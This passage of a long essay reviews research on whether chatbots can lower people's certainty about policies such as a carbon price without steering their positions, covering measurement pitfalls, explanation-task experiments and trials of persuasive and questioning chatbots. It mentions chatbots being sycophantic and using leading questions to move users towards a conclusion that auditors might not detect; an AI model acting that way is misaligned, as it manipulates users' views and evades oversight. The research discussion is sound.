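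- Extremity = mean of |*y* − *m*|
- Standard deviation = √(mean of (*y* − mean of *y*)²), which measures how widely positions are spread around their own average
- Share who switch sides = share of people for whom (*x* − *m*)(*y* − *m*) is negative

An example with four people on a seven-point scale shows how these can mislead. Two support the carbon price, at 7 and 6, and two oppose it, at 2 and 1. Assuming that a control group's ratings would not have changed, the net shift in the table is the change in the mean.

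| Positions | Mean | Extremity | Standard deviation | Average absolute change | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 7, 6, 2, 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.55 | | |
| After: 6, 5, 3, 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.58 | 1 | 0% |
| After: 5, 4, 2, 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.58 | 1 | 0% |
| After: 1, 2, 6, 7 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.55 | 5 | 100% |

In the first outcome, everyone moves one step towards the middle. In the second, both supporters drop two steps and the opponents don't move. Extremity falls from 2.5 to 1.5 in both, so a researcher who reported only extremity couldn't distinguish an even-handed softening from a one-sided push. The standard deviation, the average absolute change and the share who switched are also the same in both outcomes. Only the mean differs, staying the same in the first and falling by 1 in the second.

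In the last row, all four people have changed sides, yet the mean, the extremity and the standard deviation are the same as at the start. The net shift can therefore be zero even when people have been influenced a great deal, so the average absolute change is a useful check.

That measure has a weakness too, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. If the difference between two answers varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average absolute change will be about 0.8 even if the conversation had no effect. Hewitt and colleagues found average changes of 0.94 on questions about American politics and 1.30 on questions about AI, on a 0–10 scale. Some of that change must be ordinary inconsistency, and only the same figure for the control group can show how much.

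None of the five shows how certain anyone is. All four people could drop from 90% sure to 60% sure without changing any number in the table.

### Wu and colleagues' switch and shift

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tried to measure changes in how sure people were, as well as changes of side. They had 304 Americans rate factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0% (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100% (certainly true, or completely agree). The opinions came from a Reddit debating forum, and participants could not leave the slider at 50%. They then read a prepared AI response and answered again. Each person did this 24 times, with responses that varied in how detailed they were and how confident they sounded. The AI was always right on factual claims, and it agreed with the participant's opinion half the time.

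The researchers subtracted 50 from each answer, so that the sign shows the person's side and the distance from zero shows the strength of the belief. They calculated two measures. *Belief switch* is 1 if the person ends up on the other side of zero, and 0 otherwise. *Belief shift* is *a* × (belief after − belief before), where *a* is +1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it. A positive shift means the person moved towards the AI's side.

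Suppose the AI supports the statement "a carbon price is fair". Someone who moves from 30% to 45% and someone who moves from 70% to 85% both have a shift of +15 with no switch. But the first person has moved closer to 50% and become less sure, while the second has become surer. Wu and colleagues therefore also sorted the responses into five types. Because participants misread which side the AI was on in about 10% of cases, they did this twice, once by the AI's actual stance and once by the stance the participant thought it had taken.

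| Type | What the person does | Share by actual stance | Share by perceived stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Disagrees with the AI, then comes over to its side | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| Reinforcement | Agrees with the AI and becomes surer | 28.7% | 32.6% |
| Weakening | Disagrees with the AI and still does, but less strongly | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Unchanged | Gives the same answer | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Deviation | Moves away from the AI's side | 19.3% | 12.2% |

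Reinforcement was about three times as common as weakening. People shifted towards the AI by an average of 15.4 points on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions, and those with weaker initial beliefs moved further. Detailed responses produced more switches than brief ones, and responses in a neutral tone produced more than hesitant ones. Very confident responses moved people further towards the AI than hesitant ones did, but did not produce more switches.

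These are useful measures of how strongly an AI response pulls people towards its position, but that pull is not the same as steering in the sense used here. On opinions, the AI argued for and against the statements about equally often, so an average shift of 10.9 points towards its position could leave the public's average position almost unchanged. An AI with the same pull that always argued for the carbon price would move the average a long way.

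The slider is a bigger problem for measuring doubt. It combines position and certainty in one number, so a person who becomes less sure necessarily moves towards the other side. Someone who fully supports a carbon price but has come to doubt their reasons for it cannot show this on the slider. The deviation category also mixes two groups, because its formula includes both people who agreed with the AI and became less sure and people who disagreed with it and became more sure.

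The study also had no control group. Every participant read AI responses, so we can't tell how much their answers would have changed without them. The slider showed people their first answer while they gave the second, which may have encouraged them to stay near it.

### When certainty seems to fall by itself

If researchers recruit people because they are very certain, those people will probably be less certain the next time anyone asks. This is regression to the mean, which occurs whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of students with extremely high marks in a midterm exam, who on average do less well in the final. Their marks fall because the first mark was partly luck, which seldom repeats, and not because they have become less able.

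On average, a person's second rating will be the group's mean plus *r* times the difference between the first rating and that mean, where *r* is the correlation between the two ratings. If certainty about the carbon price averages 60% and *r* is 0.7, people who were 90% sure the first time will average 60 + 0.7 × 30 = 81% the second time, a drop of 9 points without any chatbot. This may partly explain why Graham's respondents became less sure of their wrong answers between surveys.

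Positions also regress toward the mean. If a study recruits people with strong views, their positions will be less extreme on average when measured again, and if it recruits more strong supporters than strong opponents, average support will fall too. A control group recruited in the same way should show the same falls, so subtracting its change from the treatment group's removes them.

A control group helps less when participants say what they think the researchers want to hear. After being asked for ten minutes how sure they are, most people could guess that the study is about doubt, and some may report a little more doubt as a result. The control group, who chatted about travel, have no such hint. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that such effects probably have limited impact and that good design normally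 deals with them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial offers some indirect reassurance. When they told people that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, opinions moved about half as far, whereas participants eager to please would presumably have moved further.

I expect the problem to be worse for certainty than for position, because saying "a bit less sure" is easy and sounds modest.

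Researchers can pay people according to their Brier scores on factual questions, so that understating their confidence tends to lower their pay. They can also make understatement less likely by running the follow-up as a separate survey that doesn't mention the chatbot.

### Why "no significant shift" does not mean "no shift"

Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group and positions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25. Certainty falls significantly, while the net shift in position is −1 point and not significant. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true shifts reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −8 to +6. The trial can't rule out an 8-point push against the carbon price, so it doesn't show that the chatbot lowered certainty without steering anyone.

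This mistake is very common. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a nonsignificant finding and estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles treat it as showing no effect. A related error is to conclude that the chatbot treated the two sides differently because certainty fell significantly among supporters but not among opponents. As *Interaction effect* explains, a nonsignificant result in one group does not show that nothing happened there. Researchers have to test the difference between the two falls directly.

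An equivalence test can show that a shift is too small to matter, though no statistical test can show that it is exactly zero. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose bounds, say −2 and +2 points, and run two one-sided tests, one to reject shifts of −2 or lower and one to reject shifts of +2 or higher. If both tests reject their range, researchers can treat the shift as practically zero. With the usual 5% error rate, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds.

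Combined with an ordinary significance test, this gives four possible results:

- The shift is equivalent to zero and not significantly different from it. This is the result that supporters of the separability view need.
- It is significantly different from zero and not equivalent, which is evidence of steering.
- It is significantly different from zero but still equivalent, meaning that the chatbot has a real but negligible effect.
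- It is neither, and the trial was too small to tell.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether labelling a chatbot as AI changed how far it moved people. They set bounds of ±3.7 points in advance. The estimated difference was 0.06 points, and its 90% interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, fell within those bounds, so they could conclude that the label made no meaningful difference. With bounds of ±2, the same data would have narrowly failed the test.

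The choice of bounds therefore needs a justification. In medicine, this can come from patients' own reports. *Making 'null effects' informative* cites a 9-point difference on a 100-point scale as the smallest that people with back pain notice as "slightly better". For policy, the bounds could be based on how many people a shift would move across the midpoint. If positions follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint with a standard deviation of 25, shifting everyone 2 points in the same direction moves about 3% of the population across it. That could decide a close referendum, so bounds much wider than ±2 would be hard to defend.

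### How many people a trial needs

Bounds that narrow require large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 2 points, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people in each group is

2 × SD² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ shift² = 2 × 625 × 7.84 ÷ 4 = 2,450.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A trial with 200 people per group could reliably detect only shifts of about 7 points or more. An equivalence test needs slightly more people. Lakens's formula gives about 2,680 per group to rule out shifts of more than 2 points in either direction, if the true shift is zero.

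Researchers need fewer people if they adjust for participants' earlier answers, because much of the variation in final positions existed before the conversation. If earlier answers account for 45% of that variation, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed when planning their trial, researchers need 55% as many people, or about 1,350 per group to detect the shift and 1,470 to rule it out.

However, asking people the same question twice can reduce the measured effect. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six experiments on each of three samples, with 13,163 Americans in all, and compared people who answered once with people who answered twice. The measured effect was smaller among those who answered twice in 16 of the 18 comparisons, perhaps because people want to seem consistent. In one sample,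 for instance, telling people that foreign aid takes about 1% of the federal budget raised support for it by 8.9 points out of 100 among those asked only afterwards, but by 6.5 points among those also asked before.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most studies, because the added precision usually outweighs the small bias. But in a trial meant to show that nobody was steered, the bias makes that finding more likely. If it shrank effects by a fifth, a true shift of 2.4 points would be measured as 1.9, just inside the bounds. Researchers could guard against this by asking a random subset of participants for their position only at the end.

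Comparing the two sides takes the most participants. Again assuming a standard deviation of 25 and no adjustment, it would take about 19,600 people to detect a 2-point difference between the fall in supporters' certainty and the fall in opponents', four times as many as to detect a 2-point fall overall. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 3,100.

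## Whether explaining a policy makes people less certain of it

Most people would say they know how a zip works, but when asked to write down how the slider joins the two rows of teeth, they often find that they can't. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this overestimate of one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. A chatbot could ask people to explain how a carbon price works and give no opinions or facts itself, so this looks like a promising way to lower certainty without steering. Researchers have tried the task on political policies for more than a decade, mostly with people typing into survey forms.

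### The explanation task

*Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out Rozenblit and Keil's procedure:

1. Participants learned to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylinder lock, and then read an expert's explanation.
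5. They rated their understanding again.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard task that now has only three stages. Participants rate how well they understand something, explain it, and then rate their understanding again. The explanation has to include every detail from the first step to the last and show how each step leads to the next. For a carbon price, an answer might begin by saying that the charge makes coal-fired electricity more expensive, so power companies burn less coal. It would then have to cover what they burn instead, how much of the cost reaches household bills, how households respond and where the revenue goes.

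People usually rate their understanding of devices and natural processes, such as earthquakes, lower after trying to explain them. They judge their knowledge of capital cities, film plots and recipes more accurately. Yılmaz (2021), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues*, summarises Rozenblit and Keil's reasons for the difference. People either know the capital of Brazil or they don't, but they have no such clear test for whether an explanation is complete, and they explain things so rarely that they have few past failures to learn from. They also mistake a general understanding for a detailed one, as when someone who knows that brakes stop a car assumes they know how brakes work. And they confuse what they can see with what they know, which may be why they overestimated their understanding most for devices with visible parts.

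A carbon price shares most of these features. The explanation "It makes pollution cost more, so there will be less of it" is true but incomplete, and in ordinary conversation people rarely ask for the next step.

### Fernbach and colleagues' three experiments

*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) proposes that people take extreme positions on complex policies partly because they overestimate how well they understand those policies. If so, trying and failing to explain a policy should lower people's ratings of their own understanding and make their positions more moderate.

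In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, including a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system, which limits total carbon emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. Each person then explained two of the policies. Average self-rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among the 87 people who gave their positions both before and after explaining, the average distance from the midpoint fell from 1.41 to 1.28, out of a maximum of 3. This is equivalent to about one answer in eight moving one step towards the midpoint and the rest not changing.

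People who have just written a poor explanation may feel obliged to moderate a position they stated a few minutes earlier. To account for this, Fernbach and colleagues asked the other 111 participants for their positions only after they had written their explanations. Their average extremity was 1.19, lower than the first group's average of 1.41 before explaining, so embarrassment about an earlier answer can't fully explain the difference.

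The experiment provides much less evidence about certainty. Participants rated how certain they were of their positions, from 1 to 5, only after explaining. Those who were less certain tended to hold less extreme positions (a correlation of −0.75 between uncertainty and extremity), and those whose self-rated understanding had dropped more tended to be less certain (a correlation of 0.31). Fernbach and colleagues infer that explaining made people uncertain, which made them more moderate. But people with moderate positions may have been less certain from the start. The data can't show that anyone's certainty fell, because participants didn't rate it before explaining and no comparison group rated it without explaining.

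Nor can the extremity scores, which ignore direction, show whether the movement was even-handed.

#### Mechanisms and reasons

In the second experiment, some participants explained how a policy would work, while others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Unlike an explanation, a reason can appeal to a rule, a value or a feeling. For example, "Polluters should pay for the damage they do" is a good reason to support a carbon price, and it requires no knowledge of electricity markets.

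Among the 112 people who passed an attention check, self-rated understanding fell further in those asked to explain mechanisms than in those asked to list reasons. The small drop in the second group came from people who couldn't think of any reason for their position. Positions became less extreme only among those who explained mechanisms. Listing reasons didn't change extremity on average, although people whose reason was simply an evaluation of the policy became more extreme.

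This suggests that "How would it work?" is a better question for a chatbot to ask than "Why do you support it?", which invites people to rehearse their case. However, the evidence was thin, because only 47 people were in the mechanism group and the difference between the two groups' changes in extremity was right at the usual threshold of significance.

#### Donations

The third experiment measured behaviour. After either explaining how a policy works or listing reasons, 92 people each received a 20-cent bonus. They could donate it to a group campaigning for or against the policy, keep it or turn it down. Among people who had started with the most extreme positions, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons. Fernbach and colleagues detected no difference among people who had started with the weakest positions.

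The researchers interpret this as evidence that explaining a policy weakens people's commitment. But every participant either explained a policy or listed reasons, so it is also possible that listing reasons made committed people more generous and that explaining had no effect.

### The replications

Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. People again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions were no less extreme. None of the key effects was statistically significant, and only one was large enough that the original study, with its smaller sample, would have had a reasonable chance of detecting it. They did confirm the older finding that people hold their beliefs more strongly after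 justifying them, which is another reason for a chatbot to be careful about asking people why they hold a view.

*Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) reports three replications with 5,139 people in Hong Kong, run in the years after the city's political conflict and on more controversial policies. People's positions were more extreme when they set out their understanding of a policy, the opposite of the original result. Yılmaz also repeated the second experiment twice, with 241 and 250 people, and found that even self-rated understanding fell no further after people explained mechanisms than after they listed reasons.

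A Japanese study, *Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times* (Hatori and Bhandary, 2024), gives weaker evidence in the same direction. In March 2021, Hatori and Bhandary asked 500 adults to describe the advantages and disadvantages of staying at home to avoid spreading Covid-19. On average, neither self-rated understanding nor extreme attitudes fell significantly afterwards, though people whose self-rated understanding did fall tended to moderate their attitudes too. The study was a loose test of the original idea, because listing pros and cons is closer to listing reasons than to explaining a mechanism.

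Reviewers disagree about how well the findings have replicated. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts and counts both as failures. The philosopher Levy (2023), in *Too humble for words*, writes that other teams have replicated the moderating effect several times, and cites three papers. However, one of the three, *I know that I know nothing* (Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, 2018), measured the change in people's understanding but recorded their positions only once, before the writing task. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from treating two findings as one. Self-rated understanding has dropped in several studies, though not all. The evidence that positions become less extreme is much weaker, and given how small the first experiments were, I would not expect a chatbot that set this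 task to make its users noticeably more moderate.

### Sloman and Vives's reply

Steven Sloman, one of Fernbach's co-authors, and his colleague Vives defended the original finding in 2022. According to Levy, they argue that explaining a policy can only moderate people who support or oppose it because of its expected consequences. Many people may instead hold a position to show loyalty to a party, or because it expresses what Sloman and Vives call a protected value, one they refuse to trade against anything else. Someone who backs a carbon price because they think pollution is wrong may readily admit that they can't say how it would affect emissions, and see no reason to change their position.

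Sloman and Vives tested this with four policies. They expected people to judge cancelling student debt and capping the price of prescription medicines by their consequences. Stricter background checks for gun buyers and tougher conditions for US citizenship were meant to engage protected values. Self-rated understanding fell for all four policies, but positions became less extreme only on student debt and medicine prices.

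This doesn't explain Crawford and Ruscio's result, since they used the policies from the original study. Sloman and Vives point out that eight years had passed since that study. Policies often become associated with a party over time, and people who once supported cap-and-trade because they thought it would work may have come to support it because their party does.

The reply is plausible, and the comparison of four policies gives it some support. But there were only two policies of each kind, and they differ in other ways besides the values they engage. The argument about time was also a response to a failed replication, so it needs its own test. Yılmaz's results count somewhat against the reply. She chose two moral and two non-moral issues for each study and expected explaining to have more effect on the non-moral ones, but it didn't. The reply also doesn't fully account for the Hong Kong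 result, because protected values would explain why people's views didn't move, but not why they became more extreme. Perhaps people turn any explanation of a bitterly disputed subject into an argument for their own side.

If Sloman and Vives are right, explaining a policy will moderate people's positions least on the questions that divide them most. That would disappoint anyone hoping to reduce polarisation, but it could be an advantage for a chatbot that is supposed not to change people's conclusions.

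### Less hostility towards opponents?

Even if people keep their positions, admitting ignorance might make them more tolerant of those who disagree. Voelkel and colleagues tested this in two experiments with Americans. Participants first rated how much social groups differed from them in political and social beliefs. They then either explained how three policies work or listed reasons for their positions on them. Finally, they rated how much they disliked the groups, how willing they would be to spend time with members, and how immoral they thought them.

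In the first experiment, with 296 people, explaining a policy did not change the overall link between disagreement and prejudice. It seemed to weaken the link among political moderates, so Voelkel and colleagues ran a second experiment with 492 people to check. This time, explaining did not weaken the link among moderates or other participants.

The second experiment is still useful evidence that explaining mechanisms affects how well people think they understand a policy. Participants chose the three policies they considered most important from a list of ten. Self-rated understanding fell by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale among those who explained mechanisms and did not change significantly among those who listed reasons.

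Many people disliked the task enough to leave. In the mechanism group 41% dropped out, compared with 25% in the reasons group. If those who found explaining hardest left, the study understates how much the task lowers self-rated understanding. But the people who stayed may also have been unusually willing to admit ignorance, which would bias the result in the other direction. Chatbot users might drop out at a higher rate, since they lose no payment by leaving.

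### Admitting ignorance and keeping one's position

On average, Crawford and Ruscio's participants came to think they understood a policy less well than they had thought, but didn't change their minds about it. This is encouraging for the separability view, which holds that a chatbot can lower certainty without steering. But the result concerns self-rated understanding, and people can lower their opinion of their understanding without becoming less certain of their position. Someone might give up on explaining how a carbon price works and remain 95% sure that their country should have one, because they trust the economists who recommend it or because they think it fair.

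It is also unclear what the lower ratings mean. Meyers and colleagues note that people often give higher ratings the first time they answer a question about themselves than the second, even if nothing happens in between. Fernbach and colleagues' first experiment had no group that simply rated its understanding twice, so this tendency may account for part of the fall from 3.82 to 3.45. Ratings in Voelkel and colleagues' reasons group stayed steady, which suggests that the tendency doesn't explain the whole fall.

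Another possibility is that people start answering a different question. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect their phone, not how short-range radio operates. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may read "How does this work?" in that everyday sense, and rate their understanding lower when the question is clearly about mechanisms. A voter who says they understand a carbon price may mean that they know what it is for. If they later lower their rating because they realize the researcher wants the causal chain, they haven't necessarily corrected a mistake.

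#### Doubt that spreads

Meyers and colleagues found that trying to explain one thing makes people doubt their understanding of other things too. In their first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one and then rated all six again. Ratings fell for the other five devices as well as the one they tried to explain. Two further experiments, which included control groups that explained nothing, showed the same pattern. For example, people who had tried to explain a zip said they knew less about how snow forms.

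A chatbot could ask users to explain how a zip works before they discuss a carbon price, and so avoid choosing which parts of the policy to question. But failing to explain a zip is poor evidence of what someone knows about carbon pricing. A user who had studied the policy for years might become as doubtful as one who had read a single headline. Good calibration requires people to doubt their poorly supported beliefs in particular, and this exercise produces a more general doubt.

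#### Doubt that people shouldn't have

Levy goes further and argues that the task often makes people worse informed. Few of us could justify taking a vaccine by explaining how it works, and judging a carbon tax properly would take expertise in economics, public policy and climate science. We rely on people who have that expertise, or on parties and institutions that draw on it. On this view, finding out that we can't explain the mechanism should not trouble us, because "this stuff's hard and we're not experts on it". It might give us reason to rethink what our belief is based on, but not to be less confident in the belief.

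The same drop in confidence can correct one person's overconfidence and make another person underconfident. For example, two users might both say they are 90% sure of their factual beliefs about carbon prices, fail to explain the mechanism, and finish the task 60% sure. If the first relies on a source that is right 90% of the time, that user is now underconfident. If the second relies on a homemade theory that is right 60% of the time, the task has brought that user's confidence in line with the theory's accuracy.

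| | Right how often | Expected Brier score at 90% sure | Expected Brier score at 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on a good source | 90% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Relies on a homemade theory | 60% | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The first user's expected error doubles, while the second user's falls by about a quarter. Both fail the explanation task, so it does not distinguish between them.

One gap in Levy's argument is that the experiments it rests on mostly recorded less extreme positions, not lower confidence in particular facts. The argument is also stronger for vaccines than for contested policies. Levy accepts that expert judgement is poor in some fields, and that people who trusted bad experts may be right to lose confidence. Many voters also choose their experts by party, which gives them less reason for certainty than they suppose. Still, it seems right that when someone fails to explain a carbon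 price, a chatbot should ask what else supports their belief before suggesting they be less sure. If they cite economists they've read, the useful question is how far those economists agree.

### Whether a chatbot should ask or explain

Participants in all of these experiments had to produce an explanation themselves. Chatbots more often supply one, which could have the opposite effect. A user who reads a clear explanation of carbon prices may feel that they now understand the subject, without ever testing whether they could explain it.

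Aslanov (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, reports an experiment in which 102 university students answered four general-knowledge questions, such as how zips work. The experiment measured the illusion as the gap between how well students thought they could explain something and how they later rated the explanation they produced. Using ChatGPT widened that gap. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint that appears to describe the same experiment, notes that earlier studies had found the same effect when people searched for explanations online. The sample was small and the questions weren't about politics, so the size of the effect for policies is unknown.

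There are good reasons to expect some effect, though. Yılmaz describes experiments in which people rated their own understanding of an unfamiliar natural phenomenon more highly after hearing that scientists understood it. The increase disappeared if they also heard that they couldn't access the scientists' explanation. A chatbot gives its users constant access to explanations, so it may make them feel knowledgeable about almost everything. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one because they trust its source.

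People's confidence also seems to become a poorer guide to their accuracy when they work with AI. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Most pasted the question into the chat and accepted the answer. In HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, one of the researchers suggests that AI systems could ask users to explain their reasoning further, which would confront them with their "illusion of knowledge". Chatbots would then in effect be running the explanation task, but the study did not test this.

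As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have measured people's understanding, certainty and positions before and after a chatbot asked them to explain a policy. Unlike a survey form, such a chatbot could detect where an explanation stops and ask for the next step. This might expose gaps that people skip over when they write alone. It might also fail if the chatbot is sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with and validate its user, because telling someone that a vague answer is "a great explanation" would probably restore the illusion of understanding at once.

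Follow-up questions can also let a chatbot steer the user. Suppose a user says that a carbon price makes petrol more expensive, so people drive less. The chatbot could draw attention to a drawback by asking "What happens to people who can't drive less?" or to a benefit by asking "What happens to air quality?" Asking "What happens next?" lets the user choose which effect to consider, so a cautious designer would have the chatbot ask little else.

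But a user who gets stuck will eventually ask for the answer, and by then they may be unusually easy to influence. In earlier work by Meyers and colleagues, people who had failed to explain how trade with China affects the American economy revised their opinions more after hearing that economists agreed on a view than after hearing that members of the public did. The same happened after they had failed to explain how a helicopter takes off. If users regard the chatbot as an expert, they could be more inclined to accept the account of the carbon price it gives next, including its choice of which effects to mention.

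Asking users to explain a policy before the chatbot explains it is still better than only giving them the chatbot's explanation, because they at least see what they didn't know. Rozenblit and Keil's participants wrote their own account before reading the expert's. A trial could compare the two approaches with a third group that chats about something unrelated. A week later, everyone would explain the policy unaided. If people who had only read the chatbot's explanation rated their understanding highest but wrote no better explanations than the other groups, the chatbot would have made them more overconfident.

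## Whether one-to-one conversations with a chatbot lower certainty

In several trials since 2024, people have discussed their political views with a chatbot. One chatbot asked people how they came to hold a belief, another taught them about intellectual humility, and several argued with them. Few of the trials included a direct question about how certain people were. The others measured extremity, agreement or humility, which are at best related to certainty.

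Much of this work grew out of research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tailored its evidence to each of them. Belief fell by about 20%. According to PsyPost, belief fell by about 12 percentage points in a later experiment, whether researchers described the chatbot as an AI or as an "expert".

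Tech Policy Press describes a similar study of false or unsupported beliefs common among Democrats or Republicans. After a short conversation with ChatGPT-4o, people were less certain of most of these beliefs, though not of the Republican-leaning ones about the causes of climate change and the safety of Covid-19 vaccines, and 29% of people switched to the more accurate side. The researchers could count a switch as a success because they knew which answer was better supported. In a conversation about whether to have a carbon price, the same change would be steering.

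### Asking people for their grounds

The "street epistemologist" chatbot comes closest to what the separability view recommends, because it asks questions and states no facts or opinions. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* includes its full instructions. The chatbot, called Chip, ran on GPT-4 and worked through roughly these steps:

1. Restate the belief and help the user clarify it.
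2. Ask why the belief matters to them and how they came to hold it.
3. Ask what reservations they have.
4. Ask how they would view evidence against it.
5. Gently challenge their assumptions.
6. Summarise the conversation, including any points on which they seemed willing to reconsider.

Chip had no rival theory to promote, but these steps mostly lead towards doubt. Chip asks users for their reservations and their reactions to contrary evidence, but never asks what might make them surer. In one published conversation, a participant who thought that the financier Jeffrey Epstein had been murdered said they would have to accept undeniable proof that he hadn't been. In its closing summary, Chip described this as a willingness to change their view, though almost anyone would say the same about almost any belief.

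To test Chip, the researchers asked American adults in April 2024 to rate seven conspiracy theories from 0 (total disagreement) to 10 (full agreement). For each person, they picked a theory rated at least 6, choosing the one closest to 8. They randomly assigned people to chat with Chip for about five minutes, to list their reservations about the theory in a text box, or to list their reasons for believing it. A fourth group listed reservations about an ordinary claim about food. Everyone then rated the same statement again.

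Agreement fell in all four groups, and no two groups differed significantly. After adjustment for age, education, sex and ethnicity, agreement fell by the same amount, to within 0.03 points, among people who talked to Chip as among people who had listed reasons *for* their belief. It fell 0.24 points less among people who talked to Chip than among those who had listed reservations.

It would be surprising if writing down why you believe something made you less sure of it, and regression to the mean could explain much of the pattern. The researchers had picked statements that people rated highly, and no group rated its statement twice without a task in between. For example, if a theory's average rating is 4 and people's two answers correlate at 0.9, those who first answered 8 will average 7.6 the second time even if they don't reflect at all. The trial therefore can't show that Chip lowered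 anyone's belief. The comparison between groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned people at random, and it suggests that Chip added little to the effect of writing in a text box.

The effects were also weakest among people who seemed most committed. Agreement didn't fall significantly among those who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate, or among those most inclined to see conspiracies in general. The researchers suspect that many people in the first group meant that they were sure they were right. If the same is true of policy, a chatbot that asks questions will mostly lower certainty among people who weren't strongly committed to their views.

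### Questions with a hidden aim

A chatbot can ask questions and still have a conclusion in mind. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested this directly. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another, with 1,819, on how schools should handle controversial subjects. GPT-4 tried to move each person away from the view they started with, in one of four ways:

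- It wrote a single persuasive message.
- It wrote a single message tailored to the person's background and politics.
- It argued with the person for six turns.
- It conducted a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change.

In the interviews, the chatbot was instructed to ask questions and reflect people's answers back to them, without introducing new arguments, so that they would convince themselves of the target position. One comparison group read about board games, and the other chatted about them.

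The researchers wanted to vary the style but not the content. To check that they had done so, they had another model summarise the main argument of each text in one sentence, and the summaries overlapped heavily across the four styles. This is only a rough check, particularly for the interviews, where any arguments were supposed to come from the participant.

All four approaches moved opinions on schools and immigration towards the opposing side, typically by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, except that the interviews had no significant effect on opinions about immigration. The interviews were often the weakest approach, although Argyle and colleagues had expected them to work best.

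Questions can therefore steer people, though in these experiments they seem to have done so less reliably than assertions. This difference shouldn't reassure designers much, because the experiments could reliably detect differences between approaches only if they were larger than about 1.5 points, a large part of an effect of 2.5 to 4 points. The interviews were also short, and the instruction not to introduce arguments removed one of the easiest ways to push someone. A commercial chatbot that asks questions would probably also answer users' questions, and its answers could introduce arguments.

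It may also be hard to tell which conclusion a questioning chatbot is steering people toward. When Argyle and colleagues used software to map the texts by similarity, the arguments for liberal positions were clearly different from those for conservative ones, but the full texts of the interviews differed very little by direction. One-sentence summaries did reveal the direction, so a careful auditor might still detect it, but one who looked only for slanted claims could approve a chatbot that was leading everyone to the same conclusion.

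#### Arguing with everyone is not neutral

The chatbot could shift average opinion even though it opposed whatever each person believed, because the two camps were different sizes. In the schools experiment, 951 participants began with conservative views and 361 with liberal ones. If everyone in both groups moved 3 points towards the other side, the combined average would move about 1.3 points in the liberal direction.

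People with neutral views pose another difficulty because the chatbot has no opposing view to argue. In the schools experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each neutral participant a side for the chatbot to argue. In the immigration experiment, a programming error gave every neutral participant in the persuasion groups the case for more immigration. The error made little difference to the study's conclusions, but a similar error in a widely used chatbot would push all its undecided users in the same direction, and they might never notice.

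Participants also rated their confidence in their views, but only after the conversation, and the article does not report the results. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot can change people's views by asking questions, but not whether it makes people less certain.

### Teaching people about humility

A chatbot that never mentions policy has fewer opportunities to steer people's conclusions. Mahjabin and Baten had a chatbot teach people about intellectual humility in general. It first explained that everyone's knowledge has limits, that opposing views deserve consideration, and that people should revise their beliefs when the evidence changes. Participants applied these ideas to scenarios, then judged and invented scenarios of their own, while the chatbot questioned them about their answers. A control group spent the same amount of time on an unrelated conversation.

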